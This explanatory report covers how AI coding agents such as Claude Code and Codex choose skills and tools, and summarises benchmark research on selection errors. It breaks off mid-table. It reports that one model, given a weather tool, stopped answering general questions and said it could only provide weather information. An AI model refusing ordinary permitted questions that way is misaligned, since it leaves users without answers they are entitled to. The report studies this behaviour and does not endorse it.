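# How reliably AI agents choose the right skill or tool

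## How an agent decides to use a skill or a tool

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools, reading files and looking at the results until it has finished a task. The ordinary software around the model, called the agent framework, gives the model a list of the available tools and skills, runs the model's tool calls, and enforces permissions. The four most relevant frameworks here are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, all built mainly for programming.

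An agent often has far more tools and skills than a request needs, and the user seldom says which to use. So the agent usually chooses, mostly based on each one's name and a sentence or two of description. Most research on how well agents choose dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of the work on skills is only months old.

### Tools and skills

A tool is a function that the model can call. The framework gives the model the tool's name, a description and a list of arguments, and the model calls the tool by writing its name and a value for each argument. For a calendar tool, the arguments might be a date, a start time and a title. The framework then runs the function and returns the result as text.

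Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Without a common protocol, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of software (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*), so five applications and twenty tools might need a hundred. With MCP, each application and each tool has to support the protocol once, for a total of twenty-five implementations. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through MCP, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

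A skill is a folder. The one file it must contain, SKILL.md, opens with a short header that gives a name and a description, and continues with instructions in everyday language. The folder may also hold scripts, templates or reference documents. Here is an invented example:

```
---
name: meeting-minutes
description: Writes minutes from a meeting transcript. Use when the
  user asks for minutes, or for the decisions and actions of a meeting.
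---

1. Read the whole transcript before writing anything.
2. Put decisions first, then actions, each with an owner and a date.
3. If nobody took on an action, write "no owner". Do not guess.
4. Leave out anything about pay or health.
5. Run scripts/check_names.py to compare names with the staff list.
```

Without this file, any current model can summarise a meeting, but it cannot know that this office wants the summary to put decisions first and leave out pay. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, says the format is meant to supply such knowledge, since an agent may know how to do a task without knowing a team's process or what the team counts as a good result.

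When a model calls a tool, it fills in typed arguments, one operation runs, and a result returns. A skill takes no typed arguments and performs no operation by itself. It adds instructions to the text the model is working from, and these affect everything the agent does afterwards, including which tools it calls and what it leaves out of the answer. The two overlap in practice because the model loads a skill through a tool, but that call returns directions for the model to follow instead of data to use, such as calendar entries. In Claude Code the loading tool is named Skill, and on Anthropic's developer platform the model reads the skill's file with a shell command.

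Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code and launched them in October 2025. In December 2025 it published the format as an open standard, so that any framework could read the same folders. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, and people had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

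The standard mainly defines the skill file, whose header may contain six fields: name, description, license, compatibility, metadata and a list of tools that the skill may use. Frameworks differ in how long a list of skills the model sees and in which skill takes precedence when two have the same name.

### From request to action

Suppose that a user has the meeting-minutes skill and types: "Can you write up Tuesday's board call? The transcript is in the project folder."

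At the start of the session, the framework collected the skills it could find and put their names and descriptions into the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic, these take up about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill, and they stay in the context window whether or not the model ever opens the skill.

Next the model compares the request with the list. The user did not say "minutes", but the description mentions a meeting transcript, and a board call is a meeting, so a sensible reader would make the connection. The model has to make it from those two lines alone, because the five instructions underneath are not yet in its context.

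The model then makes its choice as part of its ordinary output. It may load the skill, go straight to the transcript with its general tools, or just reply. In *One Skill Too Many*, a study of similar skills installed side by side in Claude Code, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the choice can change from one run to the next. The model also sometimes reads a skill's files directly instead of formally invoking the skill, so a log of formal invocations alone will miss some uses.

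If the model picks the skill, the full text of SKILL.md loads, which Anthropic recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. The model learns only at this point that it must leave out pay. In this arrangement, called progressive disclosure, the model sees names and descriptions first, the whole file after it has chosen the skill, and any further documents in the folder only when a step requires them. This keeps token use low even with a large library, but Yan and colleagues observe that the requirements that distinguish one skill from another are usually in the part the model reads after choosing.

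Finally, the agent reads the transcript, writes the minutes and runs the script that checks names. Only the script's output enters the context window, not its code.

The choice of a skill can affect later requests too. In Claude Code, the text of a loaded skill enters the conversation as one message and stays there, and the framework does not read the file again. A wrongly chosen skill can therefore remain in the model's context long after it was loaded. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and restores the skills the agent has used, starting with the most recent. It restores only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill and 25,000 tokens in total, so the agent can lose some or all of a skill it still needs.

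A user can skip the selection process by naming the skill. Typing `/meeting-minutes` in Claude Code loads that skill directly, and Codex uses a dollar sign instead of the slash. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for Codex, calls this explicit invocation. Selection errors arise in implicit invocation, where the model chooses a skill by matching the task to a description.

### What gets into the list

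The model can hardly choose a skill that is missing from its list. Claude Code is the easiest case to follow because Anthropic documents its rules in detail in *Extend Claude with skills* and its later revisions.

Whether an agent can use a skill depends first on where the skill is stored. A personal skill is stored in the user's home folder and loads in every project on that machine. A project skill is stored in the project's folder and is available to everyone who works there. A skill in a subfolder of the folder where the session began is not listed until the model reads or edits a file in that subfolder. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud do not read the home folder, so a personal skill that works on a laptop can be missing when the same job runs in the cloud on a schedule.

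As of October 2026, Anthropic caps each skill's entry at 1,536 characters, including the description and an optional field, `when_to_use`, that holds extra trigger phrases. Claude Code cuts off anything past the cap, so Anthropic tells authors to put the main use first.

The second limit applies to the whole list, which has a default budget of 1% of the model's context window. If the list is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but removes descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. Users can raise both limits and run `/doctor` to estimate how much context the list uses. Claude Code also records an overflow in its debug log, which few users will see.

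In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley describes running into this problem without knowing the rule. Crosley had 84 skills installed in Claude Code, 82 of them with descriptions, totaling 21,848 characters. Five skills, including one for Apple's SwiftUI programming framework, were reaching the model as bare names, with no error message, although their files contained normal descriptions of 206 to 336 characters. Crosley compared the five with the other 77 and found nothing that set them apart. Their descriptions averaged 280 characters, against 266 for the others, and the two groups overlapped in file size, formatting and modification dates. Crosley then rewrote 74 descriptions to reduce the total to 9,885 characters, and all five missing descriptions came back in the same session.

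This evidence comes from one person's setup and one intervention, but the intervention was clean, and the result fits the rule that Anthropic has since documented. The rule may also explain what puzzled Crosley, because the comparison did not include how often each skill had run, which Claude Code now uses to decide which descriptions to drop. If so, the effect could reinforce itself, because the model has less reason to choose a skill without a description, and a skill it seldom chooses remains among the first to lose its description.

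Crosley's test established what was in the list but did not measure what the model then chose, so it does not establish Crosley's conclusion that a skill with no description is unreachable for the model. A name like `swiftui` still carries some information, and Claude Code offers a setting that lists a skill by name alone to save room for others.

OpenAI's Codex caps its initial list of skills at roughly 2% of the context window, or at 8,000 characters when the window's size is unknown. Five entries at Claude Code's maximum length would nearly fill those 8,000 characters. When the list is too long, Codex first shortens the descriptions. With a very large collection, it may also leave out some skills and warn the user.

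A broken skill header has much the same effect as an overfull skill list. If Claude Code cannot parse the header, the skill still loads and works when the user types its name, but the model has no description to match.

Finally, the author or the user can restrict a skill on purpose. In Claude Code two header fields and one group of user settings control who may start it:

| Setting | What the model's list shows | Can the user start it? |
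|---|---|---|
| Default | Name and description | Yes |
| `disable-model-invocation: true` (header) | Nothing | Yes |
| `user-invocable: false` (header) | Name and description | No |
| `"name-only"` (user's settings) | Name | Yes |
| `"user-invocable-only"` (user's settings) | Nothing | Yes |
| `"off"` (user's settings) | Nothing | No |

Anthropic recommends `disable-model-invocation` for skills with side effects whose timing the user should control, such as one that deploys code. It applied the same restriction to its own `/verify` skill, a long-running check that ships with Claude Code. The model could start `/verify` unprompted until version 2.1.215, but now only the user can start it. Codex has a similar setting for implicit invocation. Gemini CLI instead requires the user's permission each time the model tries to activate a skill, according to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*.

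### When two skills have the same name

Two skills can easily end up with the same name. For example, a team may commit a skill named `deploy` to its project, and a developer who joins the team may already have a personal skill called `deploy`. Before the model sees the list of skills, the framework has to select one of them or include both.

| Framework | What happens to a personal and a project skill with one name |
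|---|---|
| Claude Code | The personal skill replaces the project skill |
| Codex | Both can appear |
| Gemini CLI | The project skill replaces the personal skill |
| Copilot CLI | The project skill replaces the personal skill |

The official guide for building support for the format calls the project-first rule the universal convention, as Yan and colleagues note, but two of these four frameworks do not follow it. The difference matters in practice because Codex, Gemini CLI and the Copilot CLI can all read skills from `.agents/skills`, both in the project and in the user's home folder. A developer who keeps a `deploy` skill in each place will find both in Codex, but only the project's version in Gemini CLI and the Copilot CLI. If the developer copies both skills into Claude Code's own project and personal folders, Claude Code uses the personal version.

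Each framework has further tiers. In Claude Code, an enterprise skill, which an administrator installs for a whole organisation, overrides personal and project skills of the same name, and any of these three overrides a built-in skill of the same name. Skills from plugins, which are packages that can add several skills at once, don't conflict with these because Claude Code puts the plugin's name in front of the skill's, as in `my-plugin:review`. A skill in a subfolder also remains available when it shares a name with another. If the project has a `deploy` skill and its `apps/web` folder has another, the second is named `apps/web:deploy`, and Claude Code instructs the model to use whichever belongs to the files it is working on.

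Gemini CLI ranks project skills highest, then the user's own, then those from extensions (its version of plugins), then the built-in ones. The Copilot CLI keeps the first skill it finds under a given name. It drops a plugin's skill that shares a name with a project or personal skill, without notifying the user.

This kind of silence can mislead people. Yan and colleagues cite a public issue report in which a developer asked for a project's self-improvement skill. A modified personal copy with the same name ran instead and started working on an unrelated repository. The developer found out only by reading the output. An error like this can happen without the model misjudging anything, because the right skill may never have been in its list.

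These precedence rules apply only to identical names. If a user renames one of the two `deploy` skills to `deploy-2`, both go into the list, and the model has to tell them apart by their descriptions.

### Three kinds of misrouting

An agent activates a skill by loading it and a tool by calling it. Misrouting is any wrong decision about activation.

- The agent activates the wrong skill or tool. The user wants minutes of the board call, and the agent loads a skill for writing press summaries, which has no rule about pay.
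- The agent makes an unneeded activation. The user asks what time the call began, and the agent loads meeting-minutes and writes up the entire meeting.
- The agent misses an activation. The user wants minutes, meeting-minutes is in the list, and the agent writes them without opening it.

These labels describe the outcome but not its cause. A missed activation may occur because the model overlooked a clear description, the author wrote a vague one, or the framework dropped the description to save space. Each cause requires a different remedy.

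The three also differ in how easily a user can notice them. An unneeded activation tends to be noticeable, since the agent does something nobody asked for. A missed one is often impossible to spot in the result, because a capable model can complete many tasks without a skill. For example, the board's minutes may read well but still include the paragraph about the director's salary that should have been removed.

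## How selection is measured

Researchers measure selection with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring each answer. The benchmarks test four decisions: whether to use a tool or skill at all, which one to choose from a few, which one to choose from several thousand, and whether to load a skill in the middle of real work. A model can do well on one decision and badly on another. Many benchmarks also mix selection with other abilities, such as filling in a tool's arguments, so a high score for tool use does not always mean a model selects well.

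### Whether to use anything at all

MetaTool, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, was one of the first benchmarks to test whether a model can judge when it needs an external tool. It uses 1,040 queries for this test. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) adds cases, including queries that need a tool missing from the list of available tools.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, has since become the usual benchmark for tool calling. Early versions tested single requests. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that also covers tasks with several steps and tests whether models can abstain. In July 2025, version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a copy of the project's code.

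BFCL's irrelevance cases give the model a request and one or more functions that cannot serve it, so the correct response is to call none of them. These make up 1,124 of the 5,106 cases in version 4, according to *bfcl v4* in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit. The relevance category, where the model has to call a function, has only 16 cases, so one case changes that category's score by about six percentage points.

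The errors tend to come from words that overlap between the request and the function. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model responded to a request about traffic laws in Texas by calling a function named `lawsuit_search`. The three fine-tuned models in that comparison made an unneeded call in 6, 11 and 17 of the 240 original irrelevance cases (2.5% to 7%).

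Training a model to use tools better can make it call tools much more often when none is needed. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (October 2026), fine-tuning lowered a small model's irrelevance score from 88.8% to 75.0% on the original cases and from 81.1% to 74.4% on the "live" cases, which come from users. The tuned model made an unneeded call in about a quarter of these cases. A version trained on uncleaned data gained 7 points on the original irrelevance cases but lost 57 points on ordinary calls. A model that never called any tool would score 100% on irrelevance, so the score means little without the score on requests that have a fitting tool.

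BFCL also has a harder variant, in which a function needed for a longer task is unavailable and the model has to recognize this. Small models do very badly on it. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B got none of the 60 cases right and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B got 11.7%. The paper's training method raised these scores to 15.6% and 31.7%, respectively.

Models can reject an irrelevant function more easily than a tool that is on topic but unnecessary. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case with 500 questions in ten subjects. For example, a model with a tool for looking up the current weather might be asked which atmospheric layer contains most weather, a question it can answer without the tool's help. Each of six models answered every question once without the tool and once with it available.

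| Model | Called the unneeded tool | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.4% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.4% | 99.6% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0% | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.0% | 94.8% | 38.0% |

Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Unneeded calls explain only part of this drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but stopped answering about three-quarters of the questions. It correctly identified an anemometer without the weather tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. BFCL's irrelevance test would count that reply as a success because the model made no call. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's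 scope raised Flash-Lite's share of correct answers to 64.4%, though in general the instruction somewhat reduced tool use where the tool was needed.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the wide gap between Grok and Gemini suggests that the problem depends on how a developer trains its models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that models already have the information to avoid unneeded calls but don't act on it. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments with some tasks that need a tool and some that don't. A method that uses this information cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

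For skills, the most direct evidence on newer models comes from *Skill-Use*, a benchmark published in August 2026 by Han, Xu and colleagues. They wrote 53 tasks that share a topic with a skill but do not require its procedure. Many of the tasks likely to trigger the skill by mistake were requests for a document, such as release notes, about something the skill covers. They ran six models in Claude Code and counted how often each model did not use the skill.

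All six models made the same choice on 44 of the 53 tasks, and sometimes they all loaded the unneeded skill. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did most of the unneeded loading on the other nine. These two were also among the best at using skills that fit, and across all six models, those better at using fitting skills tended to be worse at ignoring unneeded ones. Six models are too few to establish a general trade-off, but a developer who picks a model because it loads skills reliably should probably expect it to load some unneeded ones too.

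### Which of a few

The larger part of MetaTool gives the model a request and a short list of tools. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes 4,287 such cases, drawn from 199 tools and divided into four groups. In the first group, the tools are similar, such as one for Sudoku and one for tic-tac-toe. In the second, the right choice depends on who the user is, such as a student or a software engineer. The third has no suitable tool, and the fourth requires more than one. An answer is correct if it matches the labelled tool or tools, or if the model selects none when nothing fits.

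BFCL's cases with several functions are similar, but the model also has to write the complete call. The scorer splits the call into its function name and arguments and compares these with the accepted answer, usually without running the call. A model that picks the right calendar function but enters the wrong date fails, just as if it had picked the wrong function.

This makes BFCL accuracy a poor measure of selection alone. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that the most common error for one of three models was making the wrong number of calls, which happened in 36% of 200 BFCL cases that offered a choice of functions and required several calls. When the number was right but the answer was still wrong, the error was usually in an argument's value rather than the function's name.

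Scores on the simplest cases have risen a lot. *MetaTool* (2024), a paper on a training method rather than the benchmark of the same name, reported 78.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model on BFCL's simple calls. That was 17.7 points above GPT-4 Turbo, then first in the ranking. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a small model reached 95.5% on simple Python calls before any fine-tuning, but only 76.5% on the live cases. BFCL changed between the two measurements, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

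### Which of several thousand

ToolBench, from 2023, was the first well-known test with a catalogue this large, containing more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. Its generated requests each required one or more of these interfaces. ToolBench scored models by pass rate, the share of requests a model completed, and by win rate, how often a judge preferred the model's solution to another. Neither rate directly measures how often a model chooses the wrong interface.

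ToolBench scores are now mostly of historical interest. In *MetaTool*'s comparison, GPT-4 came first, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 8.1 points higher than ChatGPT's. *MetaTool* also notes that ToolBench never includes a request that no tool fits, so a model that always calls a tool loses no points for doing so.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how well search methods find relevant skills among 34,198 collected from public repositories. The input was a task description, and the score was Recall@k, the share of the task's relevant skills that appear in the first k results. A single search by similarity of meaning found 47.0% of them in the first five results. The best method, which let Claude Opus 4.6 inspect the results and search again, found 65.5%.

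### Counting the skills an agent loads

Real tasks often call for two or three skills at once, and the agent may load all of them, some or none. A skill that a benchmark marks as relevant to a task is a golden skill. If G is the set of golden skills for a task and L is the set of skills that the agent loaded in a run, then:

- Loaded-skill recall is |G∩L|/|G|, the share of the golden skills that the agent loaded.
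- Precision is |G∩L|/|L|, the share of the loaded skills that were golden.
- The zero-load rate is the share of runs in which the agent loaded nothing.
- All-golden coverage is the share of runs in which the agent loaded every golden skill.

Suppose that a user wants the figures from a PDF report in a spreadsheet. The golden skills are `pdf` and `xlsx`, and the agent attempts the task four times:

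| Run | Skills loaded | Recall | Task completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pdf`, `xlsx` | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | `pdf` | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | None | 0% | Yes |
| 4 | `docx` | 0% | No |

Mean recall is 37.5%. Precision is undefined in run 3, where the agent loaded no skills, so it is simplest to pool the runs. Three of the four skills the agent loaded were golden, so pooled precision is 75%. (Averaging over the three runs in which the agent loaded something would give 67%.) The zero-load rate and all-golden coverage are both 25%. The agent completed the task in 75% of the runs, so the completion rate alone doesn't show that it loaded the right set of skills only once.

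Precision doesn't count missed activations. An agent that correctly loaded `pdf` once in a hundred runs and nothing else would have a pooled precision of 100%. Recall doesn't penalize unnecessary activations, so an agent that loaded every skill in the library would also score 100%. The zero-load rate is cruder than either, but a team can calculate it from its own logs without labeling golden skills.

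*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used these measures on three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. When only the golden skills were installed, recall was 73.6% and the zero-load rate was 9.3%. The agents therefore missed about a quarter of the golden skills even with no other skills installed, and recall fell much further as the library grew. On a subset of ten tasks, again with no extra skills, recall was 73.5% but all-golden coverage was only 52.2%. Average recall can therefore look acceptable even when many runs are missing a golden skill.

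### Loading a skill in the middle of real work

Those tasks came from SkillsBench, which much of the research on skills relies on. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks in eight fields, including software engineering, finance and natural science. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. The agent receives written instructions and a folder of files. In half of the runs, it also receives skills that suit the task, but the instructions never name a skill. Automated tests then check the finished work.

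Across 18 combinations of model and framework, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 points to 25.7. The paper also gives the share of runs in which the agent loaded at least one of the task's skills, which ranged from 46.4% to 99.2%. A selection shows how much this depends on the framework, including OpenHands, an open-source one:

| Model and framework | Loaded a task skill | Success without skills | Success with skills |
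|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 99.2% | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 90.4% | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 74.3% | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 68.2% | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 54.0% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 46.4% | 16.0% | 20.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that discovering skills is usually not the bottleneck, but in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the lost performance on the same benchmark to selection. The two papers partly count different things. SkillsBench counts a run if the agent loaded at least one skill, even if the task came with three. Liu and colleagues also counted the runs in which the agent loaded all of them. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, they found that the agent loaded at least one skill in 62% of runs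 but the full set in only 49%. The 62% is close to SkillsBench's figure for the next Claude model in the same framework, so the two papers' measurements are closer than their conclusions.

The second study also made selection gradually harder. When told to load all the curated skills, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks. This fell to 51.2% when it had to decide for itself what to load, and to 43.5% when similar skills were added to bring the list up to five. It fell to 40.1% when the agent had to find skills in the large collection, and to 38.4% when the curated skills were removed from that collection. With no skills at all, the model completed 35.4%. Most of the 20-point benefit was therefore lost while the curated skills were still available.

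More loading did not always help. Kimi K2.5, running in a different framework, loaded a skill in 86% of runs when it could choose freely, and succeeded about as often as when it had to load them all (38.9% against 38.5%). Loading a skill and following it are different abilities, which Skill-Use was designed to measure separately.

Skill-Use pairs 79 real skills with 177 tasks. Trigger, written g, is 1 if the agent opens the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Compliance (C) is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent followed, and Boundary (B) is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. The combined score is:

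SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

Suppose an agent loads the meeting-minutes skill, follows three of four equally weighted steps and leaves out pay as instructed. Its score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825. If it never opens the skill, it scores 0, even if it leaves out pay.

Han and colleagues tested eight models in Claude Code and Codex. The highest average score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. The components are more informative:

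| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Opened the skill, Codex | Compliance once opened, Claude Code | Compliance once opened, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% | 59.0% | 30.4% |
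| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 57.1% |

In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the right skill about a third as often as Claude Opus 4.8 but followed it equally well once it was open, so its weakness there was almost entirely in selection. In Codex, GLM-5.1 opened skills more than twice as often as it did in Claude Code. A measurement of how reliably a model selects skills therefore applies only to the framework in which it was tested.

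### What an unsuitable skill costs

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Skills-Bench*, a set of programming tasks, from 98 public skills, writing ten requirements for each skill in a real code repository. They ran every requirement with and without the skill, in four combinations of model and framework. They loaded the skill by typing its name, so the benchmark measures what a skill does after activation, not whether an agent selects it.

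On average, the skills barely changed the share of checks passed, which went from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the 98 skills had no statistically significant effect. The worst skill, `asyncio-patterns`, lowered the score by 17 points. Logs of harmful runs show agents following a skill's template where it contradicted the task, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

Only six skills had statistically significant effects, four helpful and two harmful. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, about five of 98 skills with no effect would appear significant by chance, so six significant results are weak evidence that any particular one of these skills helps or harms. The largest effects are more convincing because their causes can be traced in the logs.

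Other estimates of the average drop in success rate are also small. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, two models did slightly worse with ill-fitting skills from the collection than with none: Kimi K2.5 fell from 21.8% to 19.8%, and Qwen3.5 from 20.5% to 19.7%. With 84 tasks and three runs of each, these drops amount to about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen. In SkillsBench, skills lowered the success rate on 13 tasks, but the largest drop, 7.4 points, equals four runs out of 54. Chance could explain the drops in both studies.

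A skill that the agent follows only in part may do more damage. Han and colleagues compared each of 779 Skill-Use runs in which the agent had opened the skill with a run of the same model on the same task without skills. When the Skill-Use score was below about 0.5, the agent completed less of the task than it had without the skill. They attribute this to the agent committing to the skill's tools or format and then not carrying the procedure through. This is plausible, but an unrelated failure during a run could also lower both the Skill-Use score and task completion, so the comparison probably overstates the harm.

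When an agent loads a poorly fitting skill, it usually wastes some tokens and time but does little other harm. The serious problems occur when the skill gives firm instructions that conflict with what the user asked for.

### Why task success can hide misrouting

In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code loaded none of the task's skills in 83 of 261 runs. About 46 of those runs (55%) still succeeded, as calculated from the published success rates. Someone who looked only at the results would count these successes as evidence that the skills worked.

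The 55% is higher than the model's 43.0% success rate when no skills were available, perhaps because agents tend to skip skills on tasks they find easy. In OpenHands, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 68.7% of the runs in which it loaded a skill. By the same calculation, it succeeded in only about 34% of the other runs, almost exactly its rate when no skills were available. Failing to load a skill seems to have lowered its success rate there, although the tasks may again have differed in difficulty.

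Success rates sometimes hardly change even when agents miss many more skills. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, a library with 100 irrelevant skills lowered GLM-5's recall by 24.6 points, but its success rate fell only from 57.3% to 56.1%. (That rate counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which makes it even more lenient.) In SWE-Skills-Bench, 69.2% of the paired runs passed exactly the same checks with and without the skill. For those tasks, testing the finished work could not show whether the agent had used the skill.

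Agents can also succeed with a skill that nobody labelled as correct. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found that invoking the exact labelled skill was neither sufficient nor necessary for completing a task. Filling the list with confusingly similar skills made agents worse at identifying the right one, but success rates stayed stable. One reading is that the choice of skill often matters less than the labels suggest. That holds for a user who wants a working program, but for the office whose minutes must omit pay, it holds only if a test checks that pay was left out.

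Skill-Use scores only requirements that come from the skill itself. Han and colleagues gave a strong model each task without its skill and discarded every requirement it met anyway. A rule such as "put decisions first" would remain only if the model did not follow it unprompted. This filtering makes missed activations visible, but it also makes the benchmark harder than ordinary work, where a model may do much of what a skill specifies without needing the skill.

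### How far to trust the scores

Almost all of these benchmarks start from a skill or tool and construct a request around it. In SWE-Skills-Bench, a model read each skill and wrote the requirements, and a model also wrote the tests. People wrote the instructions in SkillsBench, but every task comes with skills chosen to suit it. Users seldom start from a skill. They type short, vague requests, and for many of these no installed skill is relevant. The benchmark requests are also mostly in English, while real requests are not.

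Accounts differ somewhat on how closely SkillsBench's skills fit its tasks. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained file names, constants or command sequences specific to a task. But Liu and colleagues describe a task about flooding whose three skills supply the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for detecting floods, which together come close to a solution. Both accounts can be accurate, because a skill can be written for one kind of task without containing the answer. Agents probably recognise such skills more easily than those in an ordinary library.

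*SkillBuffBench* (November 2026) proposes a more realistic comparison. Experts in materials science and biology contribute research tasks and the skills they actually use. Each agent works with no skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with a whole library to choose from. So far the benchmark has a design, tasks and skills, but no results.

Another problem is that a request may have several acceptable answers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), experts reviewed 496 results from four families of tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 18.5%. The rate was 20.0% for BFCL version 4 and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench. *Forethought* (2026) describes one cause in BFCL's longer tasks, where the scorer penalises an agent that reaches the correct state by a different valid path. *Switchcraft* (2026) documents correct calls that BFCL's checker rejects because it misreads nested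 lists. With that many disputed verdicts, a lead of two or three points on BFCL is very weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

Golden labels for skills have the same weakness. An agent that loads `pdf-reader` gets no credit if the label is `pdf`, even when either skill would do the job. Such near-duplicates were rare in *Lost in Implicit Routing* but would be common in a public catalogue. Instead of requiring an exact match, some researchers score whether the chosen skill performs the core function the user needs.

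Results also change from run to run, though the changes mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark. In *PROOF-Gen*, overall scores on 240 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks varied by at most 1.6 points across three repetitions. Individual results are much less stable. In 6.1% of the pairs of runs in SWE-Skills-Bench, the number of checks passed differed by at least half the total. Most of the skills had no detectable effect, so much of that difference is probably chance. Scoring adds further variation. When Han and colleagues scored the same Skill-Use runs three times, a single run's score typically moved by about 0.14, although the record of whether the agent had opened the skill did not change.

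Benchmarks also change over time. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the 87 tasks in SkillsBench version 1.1 with an earlier set of 86 and found only 79 in common, some with altered instructions or skills. "SkillsBench" scores in different papers may therefore come from different versions of the benchmark.

Finally, a request can reveal which skill to use. If the prompt contains "use the meeting-minutes skill", the test measures obedience rather than selection. Both SkillsBench and Skill-Use forbid this, and Skill-Use also excludes the tool names and formats that the skill prescribes, as well as hints that a skill is *not* wanted. But a skill's name can still match the request by accident. In Skill-Use, giving the model a skill's full text from the start helped most when the skill had an abstract name, such as `tdd` or `moltbook-validator`, and helped little when the name was full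 of keywords. A benchmark whose skills all have names like `pdf` and `xlsx` will therefore overstate how well an agent selects from a library whose skills are named after projects.

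## Why agents stop loading the right skill as the library grows

Agents load fitting skills less often as the list of installed skills gets longer. Every skill adds a name and a description to that list, although the agent reads the full file only if it chooses the skill. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the tasks and the correct skill for each task the same and changing only the number of irrelevant skills beside them.

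### Adding irrelevant skills to the same tasks

The researchers used 82 SkillsBench tasks after excluding five that did not run reliably. Twenty-six of the tasks have a single golden skill, and 20 have four or more. For the irrelevant skills, the researchers downloaded more than 20,000 from a public skill market and drew 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 at random. Every model got the same irrelevant skills, none of which shared a name with a golden skill. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 attempted each task three times in each condition.

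The agent's prompt listed every installed skill with its description and required the agent to check for a matching skill before running any commands. A list of 1,000 skills was about 36,000 tokens long. By default, Claude Code limits the list to 1% of the context window, which is 10,000 tokens even in a million-token window, so it would have dropped many of the descriptions. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the model can see every description. Results in Claude Code could be better or worse, depending on which descriptions it drops.

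| Irrelevant skills added | Golden skills loaded (recall) | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
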